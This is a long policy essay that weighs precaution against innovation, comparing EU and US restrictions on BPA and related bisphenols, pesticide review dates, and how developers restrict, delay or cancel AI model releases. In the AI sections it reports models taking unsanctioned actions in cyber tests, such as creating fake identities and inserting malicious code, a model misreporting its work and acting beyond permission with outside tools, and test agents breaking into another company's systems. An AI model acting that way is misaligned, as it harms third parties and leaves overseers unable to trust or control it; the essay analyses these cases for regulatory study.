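Opponents of precaution have promoted an "innovation principle". The version that a group of European industrial companies has advocated since 2013 would have the European Union fully assess and address how each new rule would affect innovation. Some American advocates go further and would permit new technology unless someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm. This reverses strong precaution by placing the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology.

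The weak forms of the two principles are compatible, as a model based on signal detection theory shows. This theory, which researchers first applied to tasks such as spotting aircraft on radar, sets the point at which a doubtful signal should trigger action. A regulator should restrict a product when the test result is sufficiently more likely for a harmful product than for a harmless one. The required ratio is

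((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (extra cost of restricting a harmless product / extra cost of waiting on a harmful one).

In the worked example with the five-year study and *p* at 30 per cent, the ratio is about 0.5, so the regulator should restrict unless an early test result is at least twice as likely for a harmless product as for a harmful one. With the half-year study, the ratio is nearly 3, so the regulator should wait unless the result is at least nearly three times as likely for a harmful product as for a harmless one.

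The best policy also depends on how well the test separates harmful products from harmless ones. Suppose test scores follow a bell curve and harmful products score higher on average. If the averages differ by only a fifth of a standard deviation, a regulator in the five-year case should restrict more than 99.9 per cent of products, because hardly any would score low enough to justify permitting them. This is weak precaution, or acting without waiting for better science. If the cost imbalance were reversed, the regulator should permit nearly everything, which is the weak innovation principle. Better tests serve both principles. If the averages were two standard deviations apart, the regulator in the five-year case would restrict about 91 per cent of harmful products and only 25 per cent of harmless ones.

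The model may also explain why these disputes become so bitter. If people don't trust the tests at all, new results cannot change their minds. Those who fear the harm more will want a ban, and those who fear the lost benefits more will want no restriction, even if both groups reason correctly from their own view of how bad each outcome would be.

The reconciliation works only if both sides accept that their losses are finite and can be traded against each other. Someone who thinks no benefit could justify any risk to humanity will always want a ban. The two sides would also have to agree on the size of the losses, which is hard even with years of data, as the estimates for flame retardants show.

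Regulatory sandboxes put the compatible forms of the principles into practice. In a sandbox, a company tries out a product on a small scale for a limited time while the regulator watches. This limits the possible harm and produces evidence from use. Sandboxes suit an AI product with a definite purpose, such as a tool for reading X-rays. But a general-purpose model has so many possible uses and misuses that nobody can list the costs in advance. If its parameters leave the sandbox, the trial is also no longer small or temporary.

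In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should prepare to regulate AI instead of imposing heavy restrictions now. They object that precaution gives little guidance on what to regulate, because it starts from uncertainty about the risk. They recommend reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, better security for model parameters, legal definitions that officials can update quickly, and the capacity to test models before release. In terms of the worked example, these measures would make the study shorter and more accurate, so waiting would do less damage and fewer restrictions would be mistaken.

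This is attractive because it is useful whether *p* turns out to be high or low. But Winter and Bullock probably understate the burden on companies. They call it negligible, yet their list includes mandatory government testing, which could delay a release. They also assume that the benefits of highly advanced AI will probably outweigh its risks, which is itself an uncertain judgement. And the capacity takes years to build, as they say, so a government that starts now will have to decide about the next few models without it.

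## Choosing a measure and checking what replaces the restricted product

A regulator who decides to act on incomplete evidence still has to choose a measure. The European Union's guide to that choice is the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). It applies when scientists have identified a potentially dangerous effect but cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. The Commission wants any measure to be:

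- proportional to the level of protection that the authorities have chosen
- non-discriminatory, so that officials treat comparable cases alike
- consistent with measures in similar fields where the data are complete
- based on the benefits and costs of both acting and not acting
- open to review as the science develops
- clear about who has to produce the missing evidence.

The choice of measure depends mainly on proportionality. According to the Commission, a total ban is sometimes excessive and sometimes the only possible response. Officials should look for less restrictive measures that give equivalent protection, such as tighter controls, provisional limits or advice to people at special risk, and consider safer substitutes. Even paying for research or informing the public can count as precaution.

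Proportionality rules out a ban where a label would protect people just as well, but it can't settle how much risk they should accept. The level of protection is a political choice, so a government that wants a ban can set the level so high that only a ban will reach it.

### Restrictions on BPA, from advice to a ban

The mildest measure is advice. NIEHS, for instance, suggests eating less canned food and keeping polycarbonate containers out of the microwave. Such advice costs little, but shoppers can follow it only if they know which products contain BPA. California has required warnings about BPA in canned food since 2016, but at first it let shops put up a general sign at the till with a warning that many cans contained BPA, without identifying which ones.

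Regulators then restricted BPA in products for infants. The European Union (EU) banned it from polycarbonate feeding bottles in 2011. The Independent reports that Sweden approved a ban in 2012 on BPA in the linings of food packaging for children under three. In 2018 the EU extended its own ban to infants' drinking cups and prohibited any migration of BPA from linings into baby food. For all other food, it limited migration to 50 micrograms per kilogram.

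These restrictions cost little, because parents can use glass or other plastics. The FDA stopped allowing polycarbonate in baby bottles in 2012, only after US manufacturers had abandoned it, so the rule cost them nothing. But limits on infant products don't protect the fetus, whose exposure worries endocrinologists most. A fetus gets BPA from what its mother eats, and she could still eat food from lined cans.

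The European Union's current rule, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2024/3190* (2024), bans BPA in the manufacture of plastics, coatings, inks, adhesives and three other groups of materials that touch food. The Commission said it banned BPA rather than lowering the limit of 50 micrograms because no laboratory method can reliably measure migration at the level that EFSA's new safe dose would require.

EFSA's limit of 0.2 nanograms per kilogram of body weight allows a 60-kilogram adult 12 nanograms of BPA a day. The regulation requires the standard test to detect 1 microgram per kilogram of food. An inspector using that test would not detect BPA just below that level, but somebody who ate a kilogram of the food would take in almost 1,000 nanograms, about 80 times EFSA's daily limit.

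The German limit of 200 nanograms would have led to a different choice. It allows the same adult 12 micrograms a day, so a maximum of 12 micrograms per kilogram of food would have been roughly enough, ignoring BPA from other sources. That is about a quarter of the old maximum, and laboratories could have tested for compliance. The argument over immune cells in mice therefore helped determine what kind of measure the Union needed and how strict it had to be.

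The Commission made two exceptions. Food producers may still use BPA-based membranes to filter bacteria and viruses out of dairy products and other foods, because no alternative works at commercial scale. BPA may also remain in the coatings of tanks and other containers over 1,000 litres, because replacing them would mean destroying large fixed equipment, and a large tank has little surface area per litre of food. In both cases BPA must not migrate detectably into the food. Large companies that rely on the exceptions must report on possible alternatives every four to five years.

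These exceptions are sensible. Banning the filters would replace a possible hormonal risk with a well-known risk of infection, which is the problem Steel calls inconsistency. Their exemption also shows that a ban reputed to be hazard-based can take account of exposure.

For everything else, the ban takes effect slowly:

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | The regulation enters into force |
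| 20 July 2026 | Manufacturers can no longer introduce most new packaging and reusable articles made with BPA |
| 20 July 2027 | Food companies must have filled and sealed the packaging introduced before July 2026, and sales of the older reusable articles end |
| 20 January 2028 | The cut-off applies to packaging for preserved fruit, vegetables and fish, to metal packaging with BPA only on the outside, and to professional food equipment |
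| 20 January 2029 | Food companies must have filled the last of that packaging, and sales of the equipment end |

The Commission allowed more time for fruit and vegetables because many are acidic, which can damage a lining, and because there is no quick way to test shelf life. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2026/250* (2026) corrected drafting mistakes in the dates in February 2026. The original text had given a single final date in 2029 for all reusable articles.

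The main deadline has passed, but BPA is still in the shops. Food Packaging Forum's *EU BPA ban reaches main transition deadline* explains that companies may sell food in the older packaging until stocks run out. A can sealed in the summer of 2027 may stay in a cupboard until 2030, seven years after EFSA declared BPA in food a health concern. Neither this article nor the EU Agri-Food Platform's *EU ban on bisphenol A in food contact materials* (2026) reports how many manufacturers met the deadline. According to Food Standards Scotland, the ban applies in Northern Ireland but not in Great Britain, where the authorities have only announced that they intend to introduce restrictions.

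The worked example of restricting now or waiting assumed that a restriction works at once. A restriction on BPA takes years to work, so it can prevent less of the harm than the yearly figures suggest. The delay also lowers the cost, because manufacturers have time to change their linings without destroying food or leaving cans unlined.

### When the substitute is another bisphenol

Manufacturers still have to make can linings and receipt paper after a chemical used in them is restricted, so they replace it with another. When the replacement proves as harmful or worse, critics call it regrettable substitution. The best-known examples are bisphenol S (BPS) and bisphenol F (BPF), which have nearly the same structure as BPA and similar uses. The European Union restricted BPA in receipt paper from January 2020, and the European Chemicals Agency found that many paper makers had switched to BPS.

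In 2015 Johanna Rochester and Ashley Bolden, of a non-profit group that drew attention to EDCs, reviewed 32 studies of the two substitutes. On average, BPS was about a third as potent an oestrogen as BPA. BPF was about as potent as BPA, but the estimates varied so much that this average is not very informative. Both substitutes could also interfere with male hormones. Twenty-five of the studies used only cells or similar laboratory tests. The review is evidence of hazard, but it doesn't show that either chemical harms people at the doses they encounter. Still, this evidence was enough to make "BPA-free" a poor guide to whether a product contains a hormonally active chemical.

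Hans-Joachim Lehmler and colleagues detected BPS in the urine of about 89 per cent of a national sample of American adults in 2013 and 2014, and BPF in about 67 per cent. Not all of this exposure results from substitution, since BPF also forms naturally in mustard.

European regulators have since classified BPS as toxic to reproduction, in the category for substances that they presume, mostly from animal studies, to harm people. Yet BPS, a close relative of BPA, remained on the EU's list of permitted ingredients for food plastics until the BPA regulation removed it, more than thirteen years after the ban on BPA in baby bottles.

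A substitute can change the decision about the original product, and a regulator who overlooks it may pay for new factories while protecting hardly anyone. In the worked example with no one-off cost, a restriction that cost 10 a year and prevented a yearly loss of 100 had a threshold of 10 per cent. Suppose that, if the chemical is harmful, its substitute does 80 per cent as much damage. The restriction then prevents a loss of only 20 a year for the same cost, and the threshold rises to 50 per cent.

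That gives regulators a reason to restrict chemicals by group. The 2024 regulation does this to a limited extent by banning any bisphenol that the Union has officially classified as a Category 1 endocrine disruptor, or as known or presumed to cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm. A newly classified bisphenol falls under the ban without a new law. A company that wants to keep using one for a particular purpose must apply, and EFSA must assess whether that use is safe, so the burden of proof moves to the company. A company already using the chemical can continue while the Commission considers its application, provided it applied on time.

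But officials still have to classify the chemicals one at a time. Ingredients Network, a trade publication, reported after the ban that it covered only BPA, BPS and one other bisphenol, which manufacturers are not thought to use in food packaging. It did not cover BPF. The group rule therefore shortens the last step of the process, but collecting evidence on each substitute is still slow.

A stricter rule would ban every bisphenol until its maker showed that it was safe. This would end the sequence of near-identical replacements, and it makes sense to be suspicious of similar molecules. But it would also remove a lining that some can makers use, made from tetramethyl bisphenol F. In 2017 Ana Soto, who co-wrote the Endocrine Society's 2009 statement, and several colleagues, one of whom worked for the manufacturer, found no oestrogenic activity in it. Without this lining, can makers might switch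 to acrylics or polyesters that researchers have tested less thoroughly. A group rule with a workable exemption for chemicals with good data seems better than either a list of single chemicals or a ban on a whole structure.

### AI measures from added safeguards to a legal ban

Developers and governments can also restrict an AI model by degrees. The chemical measures in the table are only rough equivalents:

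| Measure | Effect on users | Closest chemical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Added safeguards | Everyone can use the model, but filters block some requests | A limit on migration into food |
| Vetted access | Approved users get abilities that others don't | An exemption for named uses |
| Staged release | A small group gets the model first | None |
| Delay | Nobody outside the company gets it until further work is finished | Testing before approval |
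| No release | Nobody outside ever gets it | A ban on one substance |
| Legal ban | No developer may offer such a model | A ban on a group |

Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) admits that the company had not established whether the model crossed the company's threshold for help with weapons. But the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some tests that stand in for weapons work, and some outside testers reported that its behavior was different in kind from that of any model they had examined before. Anthropic could not rule out that the safeguards were necessary, so it applied them while it continued testing.

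Anthropic's main safeguard was a set of smaller AI models that monitored Opus 4's inputs and outputs and blocked a narrow range of material, at first only on biological weapons. Anthropic did not try to block every dangerous fact, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent, because its advisers thought the danger lay in help over many conversations. Customers with a legitimate need could apply for exemptions. The company expected the models to block some harmless requests and add moderately to computing costs. It also strengthened its defences against theft of Opus 4's parameters.

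Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, which is otherwise critical of Anthropic, quotes the company's description of the step as a "precautionary and provisional action". That wording is close to the Commission's, and the measure fits the Commission's criteria well. It cut exposure to the most dangerous ability, left the rest of the product on sale and was easy to reverse. It is also the easiest kind of case, because almost everyone could use the model as before.

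Anthropic restricts who may use its Mythos models. *5 ways AI models are getting too risky*, an unsigned online article, lists Claude Mythos as available only to qualified customers because of the risk of misuse in cyberattacks and other dual-use work. It says OpenAI took the same approach in April 2026, when it limited its biology model GPT-Rosalind to trusted users. Anthropic had more evidence about Mythos 5 than it had held about Opus 4, because Mythos 5 scored high on cyber tests.

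Unlike a general filter, vetting keeps a dangerous ability available to people who can use it for defence. But it is hard to reconcile with the Commission's demand for equal treatment. A large company can prove who it is and how it protects its systems, while a volunteer who maintains widely used free software may have no security department to vouch for them, even if they are equally trustworthy and need the model just as much.

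Vetting customers also does not stop a model from misbehaving on its own, even when the customer is honest. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, most of them by Mythos 5. The actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

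OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra and then released it in stages. On 7 August 2026 it said it "cannot rule out" that the model had critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its tests and stopped internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. Less than four weeks later it released the model. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that by then OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach OpenAI's critical threshold, meaning it could potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. A limited set of organisations got access first, and paying customers were to follow within days. OpenAI reserved the strongest cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

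The delay therefore allowed time to confirm a suspicion, and OpenAI still released the model after using that time to build protections. OpenAI says in its safety overview that Astra resists attempts to get round its safeguards significantly better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good news, but it doesn't show that the risk fell, because Astra is more capable and a successful attempt would give an attacker more.

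Seven weeks after announcing that delay, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, calls the decision a rare case of a major developer dropping a new model for safety reasons. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects: it was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

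In this case, OpenAI's tests measured the unwanted behaviour directly, so the company didn't have to infer from a quiz what a criminal might do. It still had to guess how much harm the behaviour would cause once customers used the model. Milder measures would have worked poorly, because a filter on dangerous requests doesn't stop a model from lying about a harmless task. OpenAI could perhaps have released a version without access to outside tools, but customers mainly wanted the model to finish long tasks on its own.

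The decision also caused a smaller loss than cancelling a product usually does. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more models the week before, so customers missed an improvement but kept the product they had. The decision is therefore not evidence that OpenAI would give up a model with no predecessor to fall back on.

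Unlike keeping a chemical in the laboratory, withholding a model does not bring exposure to zero. During testing, OpenAI's agents had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs until 28 August. Jain made the same point about GPT-6.1 when she said she wanted development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company" or with users (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). For a model that can act on its own, a limit on internal use may matter more than a limit on release.

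The companies made all these decisions themselves. The most severe proposed American law is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 and Congress has not passed. *Reason* magazine reported in November that the bill would prohibit superintelligent AI and systems that show certain "precursor" traits, and would pause the development of advanced AI. In its headline, the magazine complained that the bill would criminalize AI that people already use.

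The bill resembles a ban on all bisphenols. It would restrict systems for the traits they share, without evidence that any particular one does harm, so no American company could replace a restricted system with an equivalent one. Its supporters could cite the Commission's remark that a ban is sometimes the only possible response, since safeguards are useless against a system that nobody can control. They would still have to explain why every system with a precursor trait poses that danger. A narrower list of traits would be easier to defend but would give developers more room to build similar systems that fall outside it.

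### What users turn to when a developer withholds a model

Customers who wanted GPT-6.1 Astra could keep using GPT-6 Astra, which was a good substitute because it had done better on the two tests that its successor failed. Others might have gone to a competitor. OpenAI announced its pause in August, days after Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were strong enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If the competitor's model is equally dangerous, the pause mainly moves customers from one company to another.

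OpenAI's policy lets the company relax its requirements if a rival lacks comparable safeguards, a clause that drew criticism (Fortune, 2025). As in the bisphenol example, the reasoning is that a restriction is harder to justify if it leaves most of the harm in place. But two dangerous models may do more harm than one, and each company can use the other to justify weaker safeguards. A chemical regulator avoids this problem by applying one rule to every manufacturer.

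Open-weight models are the most important substitute, because no company can switch them off. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. The strongest open-weight models now come from China and are still some months behind. Attackers already use open-weight models, as Britain's cyber agency found in the autumn of 2026.

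The worked example doesn't support the common conclusion that withholding a model is pointless if an open one will match it in six months. Without a one-off loss, the threshold is the same for six months as for ten years, because a short lead reduces the restriction's benefits and losses in the same proportion. A short lead is decisive only when the restriction also causes a substantial one-off loss, such as customers who leave and don't return.

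The benefit of the six months also depends on how people use them. If vetted defenders use a model to find and repair security flaws before attackers have one as good, the delay permanently prevents some attacks. A few months may achieve much less against biological weapons, because vaccines and better screening of DNA orders take longer to put in place than a software update.

The comparison with bisphenols is only partly apt. BPS has roughly the same kind of hazard as BPA, and manufacturers knew less about it when they adopted it. An open-weight model that replaces a withheld model is usually less capable, so its hazard is lower. But its exposure is higher, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody monitors what they do. When an attacker switches to an open model, investigators lose sight of the attack until it reaches a victim.

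Substitutes also affect how much benefit users lose under a restriction. A can maker who switches to BPS keeps nearly all the advantages of a lining. Some legitimate users of AI can switch as easily, so a restriction does them little harm. Others can't, such as a hospital whose task needs the best model available. If open models are good enough for attackers but not for hospitals, withholding the best model hurts hospitals more. If a serious attack needs the best model and most honest work doesn't, the restriction does much more good than harm. The evidence suggests that ordinary cyberattacks fit the first case. New biological weapons more likely fit the second, though nobody has measured this.

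### Whether to restrict open models as well

Extending the restriction to open-weight models, as regulators extended the BPA rule to related chemicals, would have serious drawbacks. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone else. Researchers can examine its inner workings and repeat each other's experiments without the risk that a company will change or withdraw the model. Small firms can adapt it without paying for every use. A rule that requires lawyers and outside evaluators would also be easier for a few large companies to comply with, which would increase the dependence on them that the AI Frontiers article warned about.

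A restriction might not work. Copies of earlier models are on machines all over the world, and an American or European law would not stop a Chinese company from publishing the next one. If only the developers in one country have to comply, their users may switch to foreign models with weaker safeguards, which would be a case of regrettable substitution.

These arguments are strong against burdening an open model that adds little to those already available, but much weaker for the most capable open model of its time. Its developer can't argue that people would get the same thing elsewhere without safeguards, because no other open model is as capable. Publishing it also shortens the lead of every company that is holding back a model.

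OpenAI's first open-weight language model in several years shows how a developer can take this into account. In July 2025 the company postponed the release for more safety tests, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (Samaa TV carried the statement). OpenAI's researchers then retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a hostile user might. The retrained model was weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3 and at most slightly better at biology than other developers' open models. OpenAI released the original model that August.

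This test rightly measured how much the release would add to what attackers could already get. But because that baseline moves, small increases can add up. A fixed limit on the capabilities of open models would prevent this, but somebody would have to decide where to set it and persuade developers in other countries to accept it.

Developers can also make an open model less dangerous before they publish it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts on dangerous biology from their models' training material. The models did about as well as before on unrelated subjects and resisted extensive attempts to teach them the missing knowledge. They could still use such information if someone supplied it in a prompt, so the method offers less protection against an attacker who already has the right documents. The models were also small by current standards. Filtering still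 comes close to the less restrictive alternatives the Commission recommends, because the hospital and the small firm keep nearly everything they need.

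## Deciding when to tighten or lift a restriction

A regulator that restricts a product on incomplete evidence is counting on better evidence later. To use that evidence, it needs a review date, a named party that must produce the missing evidence, and an advance statement of which results would lead it to tighten or lift the restriction. The date forces officials to reopen a case they might prefer to leave alone. Naming the party matters because a good study can cost millions, and a company whose product is already on sale gains little by paying for one. If the regulator doesn't say in advance which results would change the restriction, both sides can read a new study as support for what they already wanted, as they did with the CLARITY rat experiment on BPA.

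The earlier worked example shows what such a statement could contain. Suppose the regulator put the probability of harm at 30 per cent, restricted the product and paid the one-off cost. It should now keep the restriction as long as the probability stays above 10 per cent. A study that finds no harm lowers the probability, and lowers it further the more often such a study would detect real harm. To bring the probability down from 30 per cent to 10, the study would have to detect real harm about three times out of four.

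The regulator could therefore announce that a clean result from a study at least that sensitive will end the restriction, but one from a weaker study won't. The manufacturer would then know what kind of study to pay for. The Boston trial of novices using AI would probably have missed a doubling of the odds of success, so its result would not justify lifting a restriction aimed at an effect of that size.

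### Reviews of BPA since 2006

European and American regulators have reviewed BPA many times, with very different results:

| Year | Agency | Safe daily intake per kg of body weight | Years since the agency's previous review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | EFSA | 50 micrograms | – |
| 2008 to 2011 | EFSA | 50 micrograms, reconsidered every year and left unchanged | 2, then 1 each time |
| 2015 | EFSA | 4 micrograms, temporary | 4 |
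| 2023 | EFSA | 0.2 nanograms | 8 |
| 2008 | FDA | No new limit: a draft called existing uses safe | – |
| 2010 | FDA | No new limit, but "some concern" about infants and the fetus | 2 |
| 2014 | FDA | No new limit: safe at the levels found in food | 4 |
| 2018 | FDA | No new limit: existing uses still safe after the core CLARITY study | 4 |

The EPA derived the American figure of 50 micrograms in 1988, before any of the reviews in the table, and none of the FDA's reviews led to a lower one.

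EFSA reviewed BPA most often in the years when it left the limit unchanged. It did several of those reviews in response to a particular new study or one government's concerns, so it considered only whether the latest finding was enough to overturn the limit. Several findings can each be too weak to do that but together make a good case for changing it. EFSA made the large changes in 2015 and 2023, when it reassessed the evidence as a whole.

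The 2015 limit came close to having a proper review clause. EFSA called it temporary because it was waiting for results from CLARITY, a study the US government was already funding. In 2017 EFSA also published a protocol for how it would select and grade studies, but it set no deadline for replacing the limit. The core CLARITY results came out in 2018, and EFSA took until 2023 to replace the limit, which it then judged 20,000 times too high. EFSA based the new limit on an effect on immune cells in mice that CLARITY had not measured, so a review clause tied only to CLARITY would have missed it.

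In 2025 the Endocrine Society complained of "delays and omissions" in how agencies take up new science on EDCs. The Society and several other groups had petitioned the FDA to restrict BPA in food packaging much more tightly, and the FDA accepted the petition for review in 2022. The law gives the agency at most 180 days to answer such petitions, but it was still reviewing this one in 2025.

### Baby bottles and the EPA's late tests

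The FDA's best-known restriction on BPA left open whether BPA is safe. In July 2012, the FDA stopped authorizing BPA-based plastic in baby bottles and infants' cups at the request of the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association. A year later it did the same for BPA-based coatings in infant formula packaging, after a petition from Edward Markey, a member of Congress. The legal ground in both cases was that manufacturers had abandoned the use, and the FDA added the words "Decision Not Based on Safety" to the title of its 2013 announcement.

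Abandonment is a quick way to remove a product, because the agency only has to establish that nobody uses it any more. It also protects infants fairly well, since a manufacturer that wanted to go back to BPA would need a new authorization and have to show the use was safe. But the FDA made no finding about safety that would apply to other products, such as the lined cans a pregnant woman eats from. New evidence can't easily confirm or overturn the decision either, because the FDA never relied on evidence of harm.

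The EPA missed the deadlines for its endocrine screening programme. The 1996 law gave the agency two years to design the programme and three to start it, but it didn't issue its first test orders until 2009. In 2013 it chose 109 more chemicals for testing, but by 2021 it had not ordered any tests on them.

Congress had attached no consequence to delays in testing, so a pesticide stayed on sale whether or not anyone had tested it. If approvals lapsed when tests were late, manufacturers would press for prompt testing. But a lapse would be unfair to a company that had done its part and was waiting for the agency, so a good rule has to distinguish the company's delays from the agency's.

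### Europe's plan to drop fixed review dates

European pesticide law gives review dates more force. The EU approves an active ingredient for a limited period, generally 10 to 15 years, and the company has to apply for renewal with up-to-date evidence. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to end these periodic renewals for many ingredients as part of its Food and Feed Safety Omnibus, a bundle of amendments to ten regulations. The Commission describes the proposed procedure as "more targeted and efficient".

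Under the proposal, most approvals would have no end date, and authorities would reassess an ingredient when they had a scientific reason to. The most hazardous ingredients would keep their end dates. Dupré and Kpenou (2025), in *European Commission confirms weakening of pesticide legislation*, note that ingredients whose risk assessment reveals uncertainties or data gaps would also keep theirs.

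The Commission's main reason, set out in questions and answers reprinted by Agroportal, is that assessments under the present system systematically run behind schedule. It argues that national authorities could spend the time they save on higher risks. It expects the whole package to save companies €428 million a year and national administrations €661 million. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) adds that renewals and similar procedures take up significant resources "without corresponding improvements in safety outcomes".

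The Endocrine Society (2026) and two European societies of hormone specialists give evidence against that last claim in a joint letter dated 2 September. They say that planned reviews have led to bans on ten pesticides with endocrine-disrupting properties since 2011. The European Society of Endocrinology (ESE, 2026), which co-signed the letter, sent it to members of the European Parliament's agriculture and environment committees.

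The letter also opposes three related changes. The first would let identified EDCs stay in use for five years on socio-economic grounds. The second would let banned substances remain on the market for three years, up from one or one and a half. The third would let national authorities rely mainly on the evidence from an ingredient's original approval when they authorize products that contain it. The letter may overstate the second change, because *X Marks The Spot* (Thin, 2026), a newsletter otherwise very critical of the package, describes the three years as applying only where farmers have no alternative.

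Ten bans in fifteen years are good evidence that planned reviews find real problems, but they don't show that the problems would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The Commission can already reopen an approval at any time, and the letter doesn't estimate how many of the ten cases the Commission would have caught that way.

A better argument against the proposal is that it changes who has to produce the evidence. A company facing an expiry date must submit new data or lose its market. With an unlimited approval, it has no reason to look for harm, so the work falls to university researchers and already understaffed national authorities. The campaign group foodwatch (2025) points out that only the Commission could propose ingredients for review, and that it would have no duty or timetable to do so. The exception for data gaps may not help much with EDCs, because official tests leave out many hormones,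 so an assessment can look complete without them.

The Commission is right, though, that late reviews weaken the present system. If an assessment overruns through no fault of the company, the EU extends the approval past its expiry date. More assessors might solve this at less risk. Økologisk Nu's *573 researchers and experts warn* (2026) describes an open letter whose signatories cite EFSA as saying that a modest increase in its resources could clear the backlog significantly faster. They asked Parliament to pause until there had been an independent assessment of the package.

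Member state governments agreed on a milder version on 30 September. According to The Brussels Times' *EU moves to tighten pesticide rules while easing burden on producers* (2026), only low-risk ingredients would get approval with no time limit. Others would be approved for 15 years at first and 25 years at each renewal, with exceptions. The governments also backed lowering the permitted residues of particularly hazardous pesticides, including endocrine disruptors, to "technical zero" in imported food, after an impact assessment. A press release from the campaign group PAN Europe, *EU Member States back weakening of pesticide safety* (2026), calls their version a "limited improvement".

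It keeps the principle of a review date, but 25 years is a long time to wait when the hazard is hormonal. A girl exposed in the womb just after a renewal would be in her mid-twenties at the next planned review. The cancers caused by DES had usually appeared by that age.

Parliament has not yet taken a position. *MEPs pause a vote on an EU pesticides bill* (Fox, 2026) reported in October that members had set no date for a vote, and *Bekämpningsmedel på obestämd tid* (Sandin, 2026) reported in late November that they were still struggling to find a compromise. Boursorama's *Pesticides* (2026) reports that the vote will not take place until 2027. Negotiations with the governments can't begin before then, so their target of a deal by the end of 2026 can't be met. The final text could still be weaker than the Commission's, because the two members leading Parliament's work want to go further, according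 to Thin.

### How quickly evidence about AI ages

Evidence about AI models goes out of date much faster than evidence about BPA, as the dates of the Boston trial show:

| Stage of the trial | Date | Leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Participants start work | June 2025 | o3 and Claude Opus 4 |
| Participants finish | August 2025 | GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Researchers publish | February 2026 | GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 |

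The paper came out eight months after the first session, which is fast for a trial of this size, but by then both companies had replaced their best model more than once. By November 2026 Anthropic had reached Mythos 5.2, and no one has published a similar laboratory trial of a model of that generation.

Evidence for lifting a restriction usually goes out of date sooner than evidence for keeping it. If a trial shows that a model gives dangerous help, the finding remains true of that model and probably holds for stronger ones, but a trial that finds no such help covers only models about as capable as the one tested. But better screening of DNA orders could make an old finding of danger too pessimistic, and the difficulty novices had in keeping cells alive may outlast several generations of models, which would keep a finding of no dangerous help valid for longer.

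### Retesting and rewritten frameworks

Developers' early rules took account of this by linking new tests to the growth of a model's abilities. Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests at least every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. OpenAI planned tests at every doubling in its first framework. Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of further tuning. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened its three-month interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed tests.

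The legal requirements are looser. California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks once a year, by which time they may have replaced their models several times. The European Code of Practice better suits the pace of releases because it generally calls for an updated safety report at least every six months on a developer's most capable models.

The companies have also revised the frameworks themselves:

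| Developer | Versions up to February 2026 | Some of the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023, October 2024, March and May 2025, February 2026 | Longer testing interval, narrower security standard, no promise to hold back alone |
| OpenAI | December 2023, April 2025 | Persuasion removed from the tracked risks, requirements adjustable if a rival lacks safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024, February and September 2025 | Harmful manipulation added to the tracked risks |

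A company can reasonably revise its framework often, since one written in 2023 could hardly anticipate the models of 2026. Revision becomes a problem when the company changes a standard just before it applies. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security rules so that they no longer covered theft by some insiders with access to the systems that hold a model's parameters. Eight days later it applied the narrowed rules to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. The change may have been reasonable, because stopping a determined insider is very hard, but outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic had learned something new or had found that it couldn't meet the old standard in time.

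OpenAI and Google DeepMind also made opposite decisions within five months, when OpenAI took persuasion off its list of risks and Google DeepMind added much the same risk to its own. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through other means, such as its rules for users. If each company had written down what evidence would lead it to add or remove a risk, outsiders could at least have checked whether it was following its own rule.

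In its February 2026 version, Anthropic promises a public risk report every three to six months, which partly makes up for what that version dropped. This schedules regular reviews but doesn't specify a result that would oblige the company to stop.

### Restrictions that developers have relaxed

The clearest case of a developer lifting a restriction after looking for evidence is OpenAI's release of GPT-2, a text generator. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it for spam and fake news. It published progressively larger versions and released the full model that November, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The procedure was sensible, but OpenAI had not said beforehand how long it would wait or how much misuse would make it keep the restriction. By November other researchers had also built similar models, so the restriction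 no longer protected much.

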